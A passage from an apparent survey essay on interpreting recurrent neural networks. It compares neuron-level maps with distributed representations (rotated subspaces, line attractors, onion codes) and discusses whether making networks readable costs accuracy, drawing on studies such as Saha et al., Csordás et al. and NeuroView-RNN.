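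Readers have made some progress in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One described four neurons with a formula based on the largest number, the second largest and the time since the maximum ($R^2 = 0.992$). Another found that almost every ablation hurt accuracy badly, and that the network represents position as an angle in a pattern shared by many neurons. Both descriptions rely partly on observed activations, so neither is yet the derivation from weights that ARC wants.

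### Why a smaller network can be harder to explain

The network with the most parameters here has one of the fuller maps:

| Network | Hidden units | Parameters | Share with a described role | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMM network | 150 | 37,950 | About half | Silencing or doubling groups of neurons |
| Sokoban network | 9,600, in 96 channels | 1.29 million | 75 of 96 channels | Erasing and editing channels, cutting kernels |
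| AlgZoo, 2 neurons | 2 | 10 | All | Deriving accuracy from weights |
| AlgZoo, 4 neurons | 4 | 32 | More or less all | Deriving accuracy from weights |
| AlgZoo, 16 neurons | 16 | 432 | 5 neurons | Deriving accuracy from weights (not yet achieved) |

Much of this contrast comes from how the explanations were tested. Nobody has derived the Sokoban network's success rate from its weights, and Torre and colleagues did not derive the 5% switching rate from their network's weights, so both explanations would be incomplete by ARC's standard. A map with precise formulas for five of 16 neurons would compare respectably with most of the maps in this literature.

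None of the teams reported how many hours their analysis took, but the type of work differed. Torre and colleagues could train a network in 5 to 20 minutes on one graphics card, so they could quickly check whether a circuit reappeared. The Sokoban analysis required people to inspect every channel. Several ARC researchers and visitors worked on the AlgZoo networks, but they still could not explain the 16-neuron one despite "substantial effort".

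All three projects used tasks with exact rules, so the researchers knew what a correct answer was and could guess which quantities the network might need. They could also generate test cases for a specific hypothesis, such as a level with two equal paths. Sokoban's grid helped further, because a unit's position corresponds to a place in the game and a kernel is small enough to read as a picture of one move.

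Researchers get much less of this help with a language model. Its units don't correspond to places on a grid, and no short list of rules determines the next word. They can still explain a narrow ability, as Lakretz and colleagues did for grammatical number, but that leaves most of the network unexplained.

Checking every case also quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. A ReLU network is linear once the pattern of active and inactive units is fixed, and ARC could check all six linear pieces of the two-neuron network. Over ten steps, the 16-neuron network has 160 unit states, each active or inactive, and the number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

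ARC proposes automating the derivation. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the resulting explanation may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, provided that an algorithm can use it. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a method that estimates the average output of wide feed-forward networks with random weights more accurately than sampling does. ARC is still trying to extend the method to trained networks.

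## When knowledge is spread across neurons

The most serious objection to neuron-level maps is that a network may store information along directions that mix many units, and a table with one row per unit would miss that information. ARC's 16-neuron network, for example, represents position as an angle spread over many neurons, so a list of what each neuron does would leave out that angle.

### Two units and a 45-degree rotation

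Suppose a network keeps track of whether it is inside a quotation ($q$) and whether the subject is plural ($p$), and each value is 0.5 for yes and −0.5 for no. In the tidy arrangement, each value has its own unit. Training could also produce the same arrangement turned by 45 degrees:

$$h_1 = \frac{q-p}{\sqrt2}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{q+p}{\sqrt2}$$

| Inside a quotation | Plural subject | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
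|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0 | 0.71 |
| yes | no | 0.71 | 0 |
| no | yes | −0.71 | 0 |
| no | no | 0 | −0.71 |

Someone reading activations would see that unit 1 is highest inside quotations with a singular subject, which is an odd thing for a network to track. Ranking the units by correlation wouldn't help either, because each has an absolute correlation of 0.71 with each variable. But both variables remain exactly recoverable, since the next weight matrix can compute $q$ as $(h_1+h_2)/\sqrt2$ and $p$ as $(h_2-h_1)/\sqrt2$.

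Ablating a unit is just as misleading. With unit 1 at zero, the formula for $q$ gives the right sign when $q$ and $p$ are equal and gives zero when they differ. A network that guesses in the second case is right 75% of the time. One can instead remove a direction $v$ of length 1 by subtracting the state's component along it, $h' = h - (v\cdot h)\,v$. The results are very different:

| Removed | Quotation correct | Number correct |
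|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Unit 1 | 75% | 75% |
| Unit 2 | 75% | 75% |
| Direction (0.71, 0.71) | 50% | 100% |
| Direction (−0.71, 0.71) | 100% | 50% |

The last two rows show a perfect double dissociation that removing units can't reveal. Because of the tanh in a plain RNN, rotating a trained network changes what it computes, but training can still produce a rotated arrangement.

### Three levels of modularity

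Saha and colleagues looked for such hidden dissociations in October 2026. They multiply the hidden state $h$ by a matrix $Q$ and divide the result into three blocks, one for task A, one for task B and one for everything else:

$$Qh = [\,z_A,\ z_B,\ z_{\text{res}}\,]$$

They define three levels of modularity by which matrices are allowed as $Q$. At the unit level, $Q$ can only reorder the units, so each block is a set of units. At the orthogonal level, it can also rotate the state. At the linear level, it can be any invertible matrix, within a limit on how much more it stretches some directions than others. The levels are nested because reordering is a special case of rotating (if mirror images count as rotations), and rotating is a special case of an invertible map.

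The linear level matters when two variables lie along directions that are not perpendicular. If the directions are 45 degrees apart, projecting out the first variable also shrinks the second to 71% of its size. Using an invertible map makes it possible to remove the first variable without changing the second.

To find $Q$, Saha and colleagues train it together with two simple linear readouts, so that $z_A$ is enough to produce the answers to task A and $z_B$ the answers to task B. The recurrent network itself stays fixed. They then run the network on new trials, and at every time step they apply $Q$, set one block to zero, and map the state back with $Q^{-1}$. Their double dissociation index compares the damage to the two tasks:

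$$\text{DDI} = \max\big(0,\ \min(D_A, D_B) - \max(C_A, C_B)\big)$$

Here $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the drops in accuracy on tasks A and B from removing each task's own block, and $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the collateral drops from removing the other task's block. The score is the smaller intended drop minus the larger collateral drop. In the two-unit example, it is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for units and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 for directions. A score of zero means that ablation did at least as much collateral damage as intended damage, not that it had no effect.

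The networks were plain RNNs with gradual decay and 256 units, trained to more than 95% accuracy on 11 of the neuroscience tasks that Yang and colleagues had used. The main comparison was between two tasks, responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and picking the stronger of two stimuli. Saha and colleagues counted a unit as specialised if its fractional task variance was above 0.5 or below −0.5, meaning its variance in one task was more than three times its variance in the other.

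| | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised units | 74% | 30% |
| DDI, units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| DDI, orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| DDI, linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The unit scores use the units with the most extreme fractional task variance. Searching for a better selection of units raised the tanh network's score only to 0.08, but rotating the state first revealed a clear double dissociation in the same network.

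The score can't reach 1 here because a response counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target. A network that responds in a random direction is therefore right 20% of the time, so the largest drop one would expect is about 0.8. The softplus scores are close to 0.8, and the linear score for tanh is somewhat more than half of that. Small differences between levels probably mean little. The best linear map can't be worse than the best rotation, so the fall from 0.73 to 0.70 must come from an imperfect search.

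### Could a flexible map invent the result?

Saha and colleagues have good evidence that an invertible matrix can't separate everything, even though it has 65,536 entries for 256 units. They tried two more pairs of tasks that share much of their computation, such as picking the stronger stimulus with and without a delay. Even with the most favourable settings, the score never exceeded 0.052 for softplus or 0.002 for tanh.

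They ran stricter controls on ten tanh networks trained on a different task. These networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a signal saying which of the two to report. Removing units or rotated directions gave scores near zero for every block size tried, from 2 to 50 dimensions. Only the linear level worked:

| Removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
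| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion block | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour block | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

These averages give a score of about 0.28, and guessing between two answers limits the score to about 0.37. Random maps with exactly the same amount of stretching averaged 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010. The separation therefore reflects something about the networks, though the last row shows that both tasks also depend on dimensions outside the two blocks.

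Labelling directions instead of units can also mislead, because a direction from which a variable is easy to read may matter no more to the network than a unit with the same property. In the same networks, Saha and colleagues used regression to find the single direction that best predicted the motion evidence, and did the same for colour. Each direction accounted for about 77% of the variance in its evidence, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a point.

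### Why the activation function matters

The comparison of softplus with tanh suggests that the choice of activation function, made before training, can determine whether a neuron-level map is worth attempting. A likely reason is that a softplus unit can be inactive during a task. If its input is strongly negative, its output stays near zero and small changes in the input hardly affect it. A tanh unit has no equally good way to be inactive, because it is most sensitive when its output is zero and insensitive to small changes only when its output is close to −1 or 1.

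It is less clear what to expect of LSTMs and GRUs. They use tanh, but their gates act on each unit separately, and an LSTM's output gate can silence a unit completely. The singular and plural units that Lakretz and colleagues found offer a rough test. Removing either one lowered accuracy by at least 33 points on the hardest sentences of its own kind and by less than 10 on the other kind. By the formula above, that gives a score of at least 0.23, where guessing limits the score to about 0.37. Reaching that score took only two of 1,300 units and no rotation. The comparison is generous, because singular and plural are two halves of one ability, but it suggests that the tanh result for ungated networks doesn't simply apply to gated ones.

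### Sentiment as a position on a line

The running total of sentiment that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found is inherently a property of the whole hidden state. They trained four kinds of network on three sets of reviews. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance in the hidden state, while an untrained LSTM's activity was spread over many more.

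They then searched for fixed points, meaning states that the network barely changes when it receives no input. If $F$ is the network's update rule, a fixed point is a state where

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\lVert h - F(h, 0)\rVert^2$$

is almost zero. They found about 500 such states, and these lay along a curve that was close to a straight line. This arrangement is called a line attractor, because the state settles onto the line and then stays where it is. Words such as "amazing" push the state one way along the line, words such as "horrible" push it the other way, and neutral words leave it nearly still. The output weights point along the line, so the network's answer depends on where the state ends up.

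To measure how long the network remembers a push, Maheswaranathan and colleagues replaced the update rule near each fixed point with a linear approximation. Each direction of this linear system (an eigenvector) has a factor $\lambda$ by which a push along it changes at every word, and its time constant is

$$\tau = \left\lvert \frac{1}{\ln \lvert\lambda\rvert} \right\rvert$$

They found a factor of about 0.999 for the slowest direction, which gives a time constant of about 1,000 words, and about 0.99 for the next two, which gives about 100 words. In an average Yelp review of about 175 words, a push from the first word would keep 84% of its effect to the end along the slowest direction, 17% along the next two, and less along any other.

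This is a compact explanation of most of what these networks do, and it doesn't rely on individual units. But adding up good and bad words ignores word order, so it can't explain how a network handles "not bad". On Yelp, a simple model that only counts words scored 93.4%, against 95.1% for the LSTM, so word counts don't fully account for the LSTM's accuracy there. On the IMDB reviews, the same simple model did better than every recurrent network, with 88.5% against 86.9% for the LSTM. The linear approximation is also good for only one step at a time. Its error is around 10% per step, and over a whole review the errors build up until its classifications are much worse than the network's.

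The line's implications for neuron-level maps depend on how many units it involves. If it ran equally through all 256 units of a layer, setting one of them to zero would move the state by only 0.4% of its distance along the line. If it ran mainly through one unit, that unit would look like the sentiment neuron. Maheswaranathan and colleagues describe the individual units as inscrutable, based on plots of their activity, but they don't report how the line's direction is divided among them. The squared components of that direction, which add up to 1, would give each unit's share.

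### A strategy that no single unit seemed to show

A similar gap affects a study that is easy to cite as evidence against interpreting single units. Stepanik (2023), in *LSTM model predicting outcome of strategic thinking task exhibits representations of level-k*, trained a 50-unit LSTM on games of Rock-Paper-Scissors between people and a computer opponent. The opponent played at one of three levels of reasoning. At level 0, it picked moves with fixed probabilities. At level 1, it played the best response to a level-0 player, and at level 2, the best response to a level-1 player. The LSTM predicted the opponent's next move with 92% accuracy (chance is 33%), excluding rounds where the opponent deliberately moved at random.

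The LSTM was given no explicit information about levels. Stepanik trained a separate small classifier for each round of the game to predict the opponent's level from the LSTM's 50 hidden activations. Before the game had revealed anything about the level, the classifiers' confidence was spread evenly over the possible levels. Within a few rounds, they were right in over 99% of test cases. When Stepanik joined together two games with different levels, the classifiers were briefly uncertain after the switch and then predicted the new level.

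The evidence that no single unit encodes the level is much weaker. Stepanik plotted the 50 activations, saw no obvious pattern, and concluded that the information lay in their combination. Stepanik did not rank the units, train a classifier on a single unit, or run an ablation, all of which would be quick in a layer of 50.

The decoding result also needs a comparison with an untrained LSTM. The classifiers had their own hidden layer, so they could have computed the level from a memory of recent rounds even if the LSTM never did.

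### Storing tokens by size

In all the cases so far, a suitable change of coordinates would separate the variables. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes networks where this seems impossible. The networks are GRUs trained to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. Those with 48 units repeated 95% of sequences without an error, those with 64 units repeated 97%, and larger ones repeated all of them.

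The small networks appear to give every symbol a direction and to show its position in the sequence by size. Here is a simplified version with two units. Let A be (1, 0), B be (0, 1) and C be (−1, 0), and multiply the first symbol by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. The sequence B, A, C becomes

$$(0, 1) + 0.1\,(1, 0) + 0.01\,(-1, 0) = (0.09,\ 1)$$

The largest part points towards B, so the network outputs B. It receives this output as its next input and subtracts B, which leaves (0.09, 0). This remainder points towards A. Subtracting 0.1 times A leaves (−0.01, 0), which points towards C. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next.

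Every position uses the same directions, so no rotation or stretching can put the second symbol in a block of its own. The network therefore can't be mapped by unit or by subspace. The advantage of sharing directions is that the network needs fewer of them. With 30 symbols and nine positions, the onion needs only 30, while separate directions for each position would have to distinguish 270 combinations in 64 units.

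Csordás and colleagues tested three explanations by changing the state after the network had read the whole sequence. For the "own subspace" explanation, they learned a rotation and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then copied the dimensions for some positions from another sequence's state and checked whether the network repeated the correct mixture of the two. The second explanation used subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols. For the onion explanation, they learned a vector for each symbol and a scale for each position, subtracted the old symbol at that scale and added a new one. These are the shares of cases in which the network produced the intended sequence:

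| Explanation | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The first test is harder than the onion test because it changes about half of the positions at once instead of one. But the pair test also changes one symbol at a time, and it fails just as badly in the small networks. The onion test succeeds even in large networks that have separate subspaces, so success on that test alone doesn't identify an onion. The evidence for an onion is that the small networks pass the onion test and fail the other two. Results from ordinary probes also support this. At 64 units, neither a linear probe nor a more powerful one could read off the whole sequence at once, while a probe designed to peel off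 layers was 98% accurate.

The gates show how each kind of network stores its symbols. With 64 units, all the update gates close together and gradually, so each new symbol enters at a smaller scale than the last. With 1,024 units, different units' gates shut sharply at different positions, and each shut gate freezes what its unit holds. Csordás and colleagues describe the resulting subspaces as aligned with the units. So the largest network may be the one that a neuron-level map suits best, with rows such as "holds the fourth symbol". (Their test allowed a rotation, so it doesn't show how well the unrotated units would have done.)

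It's unclear how much onions matter outside this task. They let a network recover items only in order or in reverse order, and they appeared only when the network was short of space. Csordás and colleagues suspect that LSTMs would also benefit from them but did not test any.

### An equation in place of the neurons

A code can also be spread across every unit and still have an exact description. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, studied GRUs that reverse lists of up to six letters. An encoder turns the list into one vector, and a decoder produces the reversed list from it. They replaced the encoder with this equation:

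$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Each letter has a vector $f$ and each position has a vector $r$. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in $f$ by every number in $r$, so (1, 2) and (3, 1) give 3, 1, 6 and 2. The equation adds up these products for all the letters, and $W$ and $b$ stretch, rotate and shift the result. McCoy and colleagues fitted the vectors, $W$ and $b$ to the encoder's output, then gave the equation's output to the original decoder.

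When the position vectors recorded a letter's place from both ends of the list, the decoder produced the entire list correctly at least 99.98% of the time in ten trained networks. Counting only from the right did nearly as well, which makes sense for a network that has to start with the last letter, while counting only from the left did poorly. Describing each letter by its two neighbours also did worse, even though this gives 729 possible roles, compared with 21 for counting from both ends. The number of fitted values alone therefore doesn't explain the success.

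The researchers had to guess the list of possible positions. A fit also shows only that the equation includes what the decoder needs, and the equation could include more than the network represents.

The result shows that one can describe the state precisely without labelling any units. Whether labels would also have worked depends on $W$, so the result is not evidence that the units are unreadable. If $W$ were simple, the equation would describe a network with separate units for each position, which anyone could read directly. An onion also fits the equation, because it is a sum of terms that each combine a symbol with a position.

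### The case for neurons

In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Their evidence comes from transformers, where the usual alternative to neurons is a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network trained to represent activations using a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the model's own neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders.

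In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its two poles. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Many responses that seemed unrelated turned out to extend one idea. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how far one looks into weak activations.

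In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) added experiments on a related model that routes each word to a few specialised blocks of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero at each pass raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron. From the description alone, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because most random text is about something else, so a description that is too broad would often pass. A harder test replaced the neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

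In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written as part of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They accept part of the objection, because making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, though these generally represent concepts related to the fact.

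But readable neurons don't guarantee a short explanation. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the removal experiment on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or word fragment fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron had a good label, nobody could read that many labels to explain a single prediction.

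### Why transformer neurons are a different case

These figures are all for neurons in a transformer's feed-forward blocks. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) describes such a neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, the vector passed from layer to layer. The neuron computes its activation afresh at each position in the text and stores no value from the previous one. If the information is used later, other parts of the model have to carry it.

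A recurrent unit responds to the current input and also holds part of the network's only memory. It may hold information for 50 words before the network uses it, and in the meantime its activation may be unrelated to the current text. A recurrent unit also has no single fixed effect. An LSTM unit, for example, feeds three gates and a candidate value in every unit of its layer, as well as the output.

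This difference helps to reconcile the two sides. Saha and colleagues also studied language models, and in GPT-2 XL they could not separate syntax from meaning by reordering units. Their selectivity score for syntax was 0.00 with reordering, 0.85 with rotation and 0.95 with an invertible map. They measured this by looking up similar sentences, not by ablation. But their units were coordinates of a layer's output, averaged over the sentence, whereas Cammarata and the others examined feed-forward neurons. A transformer could easily have readable feed-forward neurons and an unreadable residual stream. An LSTM's hidden state resembles feed-forward neurons in having a nonlinearity for each unit, and the residual stream in carrying information onwards, so we cannot tell from either result whether its units will be readable.

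### A matching test for LSTMs

One could repeat the 2026 experiments on an LSTM language model, such as the 1,300-unit model in which Lakretz and colleagues found the number units. At each step, the removal experiment would keep the units furthest from their averages and set all the others to their averages. Comparing this with the same procedure after a random rotation of the state would test whether single units are special. If they are, keeping 10% of the units should do much less damage than keeping 10% of the rotated directions.

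Memory makes this harder in a recurrent network than in a transformer. A unit that is close to its average now may be storing information that the network uses 20 words later, and overwriting its cell state would erase that information. The experiment should therefore be run once on the hidden state, which affects what units pass on, and once on the cell state, which affects what they store.

To test the descriptions, one would write a label for each unit, use it to predict the unit's cell state on unseen text, and replace the real value with the predicted one. One would then measure how much better the network predicts the text than when the unit is fixed at its average, both at the next word and 20 words later. A label such as "plural subject" might improve predictions considerably 20 words later but hardly at all at the next word.

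The last part would apply the three levels of Saha and colleagues to the cell state, using two abilities that have little in common, such as closing quotations and making verbs agree with their subjects. It would need several training runs, shuffled labels and an untrained network as controls. If sorting units scored about the same as the best invertible map, a neuron-level map would adequately describe those abilities. If only a rotation or an invertible map scored high, the rows of the neuron-level map should be replaced with directions. Scores near zero at every level would be harder to interpret, because the two abilities might share a mechanism, or the network might be storing something by magnitude, as the small GRUs did.

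## Interpretability and predictive accuracy

Researchers who make a recurrent network more readable often report that it loses no accuracy. The significance of this claim depends on what they did to the network. Recording activations, ranking units or extracting an automaton doesn't alter the network, so its accuracy can't change, and the open question is how faithfully the results describe it. If researchers simplify a trained network or split it into parts, they produce a second model and have to compare its accuracy with the original's. If they build or train a network to be readable, they have to compare it with a standard network trained on the same data.

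Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee fidelity, because two models that are each right on 90 of 100 items can disagree on up to 20 of them if they make different mistakes. For example, Hou and Zhou's two-state automata disagreed with their networks on about twice as many reviews as the difference in accuracy accounts for.

Retraining a simplified network, as Baan and colleagues did after pruning their GRUs, also changes the comparison, because the final accuracy is that of a new network.

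### Splitting a trained network into modules

Imtiaz, Batole and colleagues split trained networks into one module per output label in *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (2022). In a network that tags parts of speech, for example, the verb module only decides whether a word is a verb. They wanted to reuse and replace parts of networks without retraining, much as programmers reuse and replace parts of software.

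To build the verb module, they run the network on examples with and without the label. For each unit $j$ they average the absolute activation over each set, leaving out outliers, and take the difference:

$$d_j = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{verb}} \lvert h_j\rvert - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{other}} \lvert h_j\rvert$$

A unit that averages 0.3 on verbs and 0.5 on other words has a difference of −0.2. The procedure removes units with negative differences, starting with the lowest, and stops once 20% are gone. In an LSTM or a GRU, it removes the unit from every gate as well. It then merges all the other labels into a single "not a verb" output by averaging their output weights. To classify an input, every module reads it and a vote decides. (Networks with ReLU units use a different rule, based on whether a unit is ever active.)

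Taking absolute values is a weakness of this rule. A unit with a value of 0.9 on every verb and −0.9 on every other word perfectly separates verbs from other words, but its difference is zero.

There are two versions of the procedure. One pools the activations from all time steps and gives the module a single set of weights. The other chooses units separately at each step and keeps a separate copy of the weights for each one. Imtiaz and colleagues tested 60 networks, namely plain RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs with one to four layers, on five types of input and output. The table gives the average change over the 12 networks of each type, calculated from their detailed results. The changes are in percentage points of accuracy, except for translation, where they are in BLEU:

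| Input and output | Task | Pooled steps | Separate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One to one | Type of maths question | −0.2 | |
| Many to one | Intent of a request | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| One to many | Toxicity labels of a comment | −22.9 | −0.5 |
| Many to many | Part of speech of each word | −78.8 | −1.5 |
| Encoder and decoder | Translation | +0.1 | −0.2 |

The paper's main result is an average accuracy change of −0.6%, with a median of −0.24%, across the 48 networks that don't translate. These figures use separate steps wherever there is a choice. Among these results, tagging lost the most accuracy, up to 3.4 points in a four-layer plain RNN. Plain RNNs lost 1.2 points on average, compared with 0.3 for GRUs and 0.2 for LSTMs.

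Pooling failed badly when the network had to give an output at every step. Imtiaz and colleagues explain that a module then needs information about which label occurs at which step. This supports giving neuron-level maps a time index, but a module for 50 steps would then need 50 copies of the recurrent weights, so it would no longer have the shared weights that define a recurrent network.

The modules also overlap too much to serve as a map of the network. If each of ten modules drops at most 20% of the units, the average unit is in at least eight of them. Imtiaz and colleagues measured the overlap between each module's parameters and the original network's with the Jaccard index, which is 1 for identical sets, and found averages of 0.82 to 0.83. Each module therefore keeps most of the original network, although they call the modules significantly different from it.

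The 20% limit also partly explains the small loss, because it was chosen after removing more units damaged the results. Removing a random 20% of units for each label would show whether the selection rule matters. Many of these networks might tolerate that too, since ablation studies have found a lot of redundancy elsewhere.

Modules performed worse outside their original network. When Imtiaz and colleagues combined modules to perform new tasks, accuracy averaged 2.4 points below that of networks trained for those tasks. Replacing a module with one from another network lowered accuracy by 7.2 points. The researchers leave to future work whether modules make a network easier to understand, so the study doesn't show that a readable network can be equally accurate.

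### Connecting every hidden state to the output

A standard recurrent classifier bases its answer on the last hidden state. Barberan, Alemohammad and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroView-RNN*, connect the hidden states from all $T$ steps to one linear classifier:

$$\text{scores} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(V^{(t)}\big)^{\top}\, \mathrm{ReLU}\big(h^{(t)}\big)$$

Each step has its own weight matrix $V^{(t)}$, so every unit has a separate weight for each class at each step. If a unit's activation at step 10 is 0.8 and its weight for a class at that step is 0.5, it adds 0.4 to that class's score. The change works with plain RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs.

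Barberan and colleagues compared the two designs on 20 datasets from the UCR archive, a standard collection of time series. Each cell in the table shows the standard network's accuracy in per cent, followed by that of its NeuroView version. The last column shows the best result from three networks whose classifier receives a simple average of the hidden states.

| Dataset | Plain RNN | GRU | LSTM | Best with averaging |
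|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adiac | 35.8 → 69.6 | 37.1 → 68.3 | 49.6 → 74.7 | 31.5 |
| BME | 88.7 → 99.3 | 94.7 → 98.7 | 80.0 → 98.7 | 84.7 |
| CBF | 60.7 → 97.8 | 94.6 → 98.4 | 90.0 → 98.6 | 99.8 |
| Chinatown | 74.3 → 98.0 | 97.4 → 97.1 | 97.7 → 98.5 | 98.8 |
| Chlorine Concentration | 58.2 → 84.0 | 60.1 → 78.2 | 57.7 → 72.4 | 57.1 |
| Fungi | 49.5 → 96.8 | 58.6 → 98.9 | 68.8 → 99.5 | 75.3 |
| Ham | 69.5 → 78.1 | 68.6 → 81.0 | 69.5 → 78.1 | 81.9 |
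| Haptics | 42.2 → 46.4 | 41.6 → 46.1 | 41.9 → 45.8 | 44.5 |
| Herring | 67.2 → 68.8 | 67.2 → 73.4 | 68.8 → 68.8 | 68.8 |
| Insect Regular, Insect Small | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 |
| InsectWingbeat | 28.9 → 64.3 | 49.3 → 64.5 | 43.6 → 63.9 | 46.4 |
| Meat | 48.3 → 96.7 | 50.0 → 96.7 | 50.0 → 96.7 | 86.7 |
| OliveOil | 46.7 → 93.3 | 50.0 → 93.3 | 40.0 → 93.3 | 80.0 |
| Plane | 89.5 → 99.0 | 79.0 → 100 | 95.2 → 99.0 | 98.1 |
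| Rock | 64.0 → 80.0 | 74.0 → 76.0 | 68.0 → 82.0 | 62.0 |
| SmoothSubspace | 91.3 → 91.3 | 89.3 → 96.0 | 90.7 → 94.0 | 91.3 |
| Synthetic Control | 99.7 → 99.7 | 98.7 → 99.3 | 98.3 → 99.3 | 97.3 |
| UMD | 74.3 → 100 | 99.3 → 100 | 86.8 → 100 | 92.4 |
| Wine | 59.3 → 100 | 59.3 → 100 | 63.0 → 100 | 79.6 |

Of the 60 comparisons with a standard network, NeuroView won 50, tied nine and lost one, the GRU comparison on Chinatown. The averaging networks beat every NeuroView version on the CBF, Chinatown and Ham datasets.

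On film reviews, NeuroView was less accurate than the standard networks in every comparison. The standard GRU scored 91.9%, 91.5% and 90.0% with three kinds of word vectors, and the NeuroView GRU scored 90.1%, 89.6% and 87.8%. Barberan and colleagues attribute this to the zeros they had to add to bring every review to 1,000 words. NeuroView was 2 to 7 percentage points more accurate at recognising actions in video, but its classifier also received features directly from the image network, and the standard networks were trained with a learning rate ten times lower.

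The gains on time series are large, but the networks differ in size as well as interpretability. Series in the Rock dataset have 2,844 steps and fall into four classes. With 128 units, the NeuroView classifier has about 1.46 million weights, compared with 512 for a classifier that uses only the last state. A GRU of that size has only 49,152 recurrent weights, so nearly all of the NeuroView network's weights are in the output layer. Some of the standard networks also seem to have trained poorly. The LSTM scored exactly 40% on OliveOil at all three sizes tried, possibly because it assigned nearly every item to the same class.

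The most useful missing control is a NeuroView network with random recurrent weights. Series in these datasets all have the same length, so a linear classifier with a separate weight for every step could account for much of the accuracy on its own. If the random network were nearly as accurate as the trained one, the gain would come from the output layer.

### What the output weights explain

NeuroView's output weights exactly describe the last part of the computation, from hidden states to scores, but not how a unit got its activation. A unit with a large weight at step 50 may be responding to the input at that step or retaining information from step 3. Telling these apart requires interpreting the recurrent weights, which is as hard as before.

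Even the importance of a step is uncertain, because Barberan and colleagues mostly look at the average weight over all units at that step. Positive and negative weights can cancel in the average, and a large weight on a unit with zero activation contributes nothing. Weight times activation, the contribution that Xin and colleagues used, would be a better measure.

Their removal test gives a strange result. In a GRU for the Chinatown data, which has 24 steps and two classes, they set the inputs at the steps with the highest weights to zero:

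| Steps removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96.4% |
| 1 | 72.7% |
| 5 | 43.9% |
| 10 | 89.5% |

The first three rows are what a good ranking should produce, but the recovery after ten removals is not. Barberan and colleagues attribute the recovery to also removing steps with negative weights. Another possible reason is that changing one input also changes all the later hidden states, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the removed steps. They don't compare these results with removing random steps.

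The weights make even less sense for text, where the weight for step 200 applies to whichever word comes 200th. For the negative class, Barberan and colleagues found words such as "dodgy" and "pointless", along with pronouns and prepositions, at the highest-weighted positions in the highest-scoring reviews. Strongly negative reviews contain many negative words anyway. NeuroView can help to find when a network separates its classes, as a similar output layer did for the brain recordings of Oliva and colleagues, but it doesn't label the recurrent units.

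### Many small networks in parallel

*ParaRNN* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces one large recurrent network with many small ones, usually of two units each, that run in parallel. Each unit receives recurrent input only from itself and its partner, and a further layer combines the results. With 128 units, this reduces the number of recurrent weights from 16,384 to 256, though a linear combining layer adds another 16,384 weights.

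In a two-unit network without an activation function, the effect of a past input can change over time in only a few ways. Usually, it either fades steadily or oscillates as it fades. For example, if the recurrent weights shrink the pair's state to 90% of its size and rotate it by 30 degrees at each step, an input's effect returns to its original direction after 12 steps, at 28% of its original strength. Cai and colleagues call these patterns recurrence features. They recommend pairs because a single unit can't produce the smooth rotation.

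Cai and colleagues also prove that, after a change of coordinates, blocks of two can approximate the recurrent matrix of any larger network arbitrarily closely. The result holds exactly only for networks without an activation function. They acknowledge that the activation function can speed up forgetting or reset the memory, so the two patterns are only a guide to how a pair of tanh neurons behaves.

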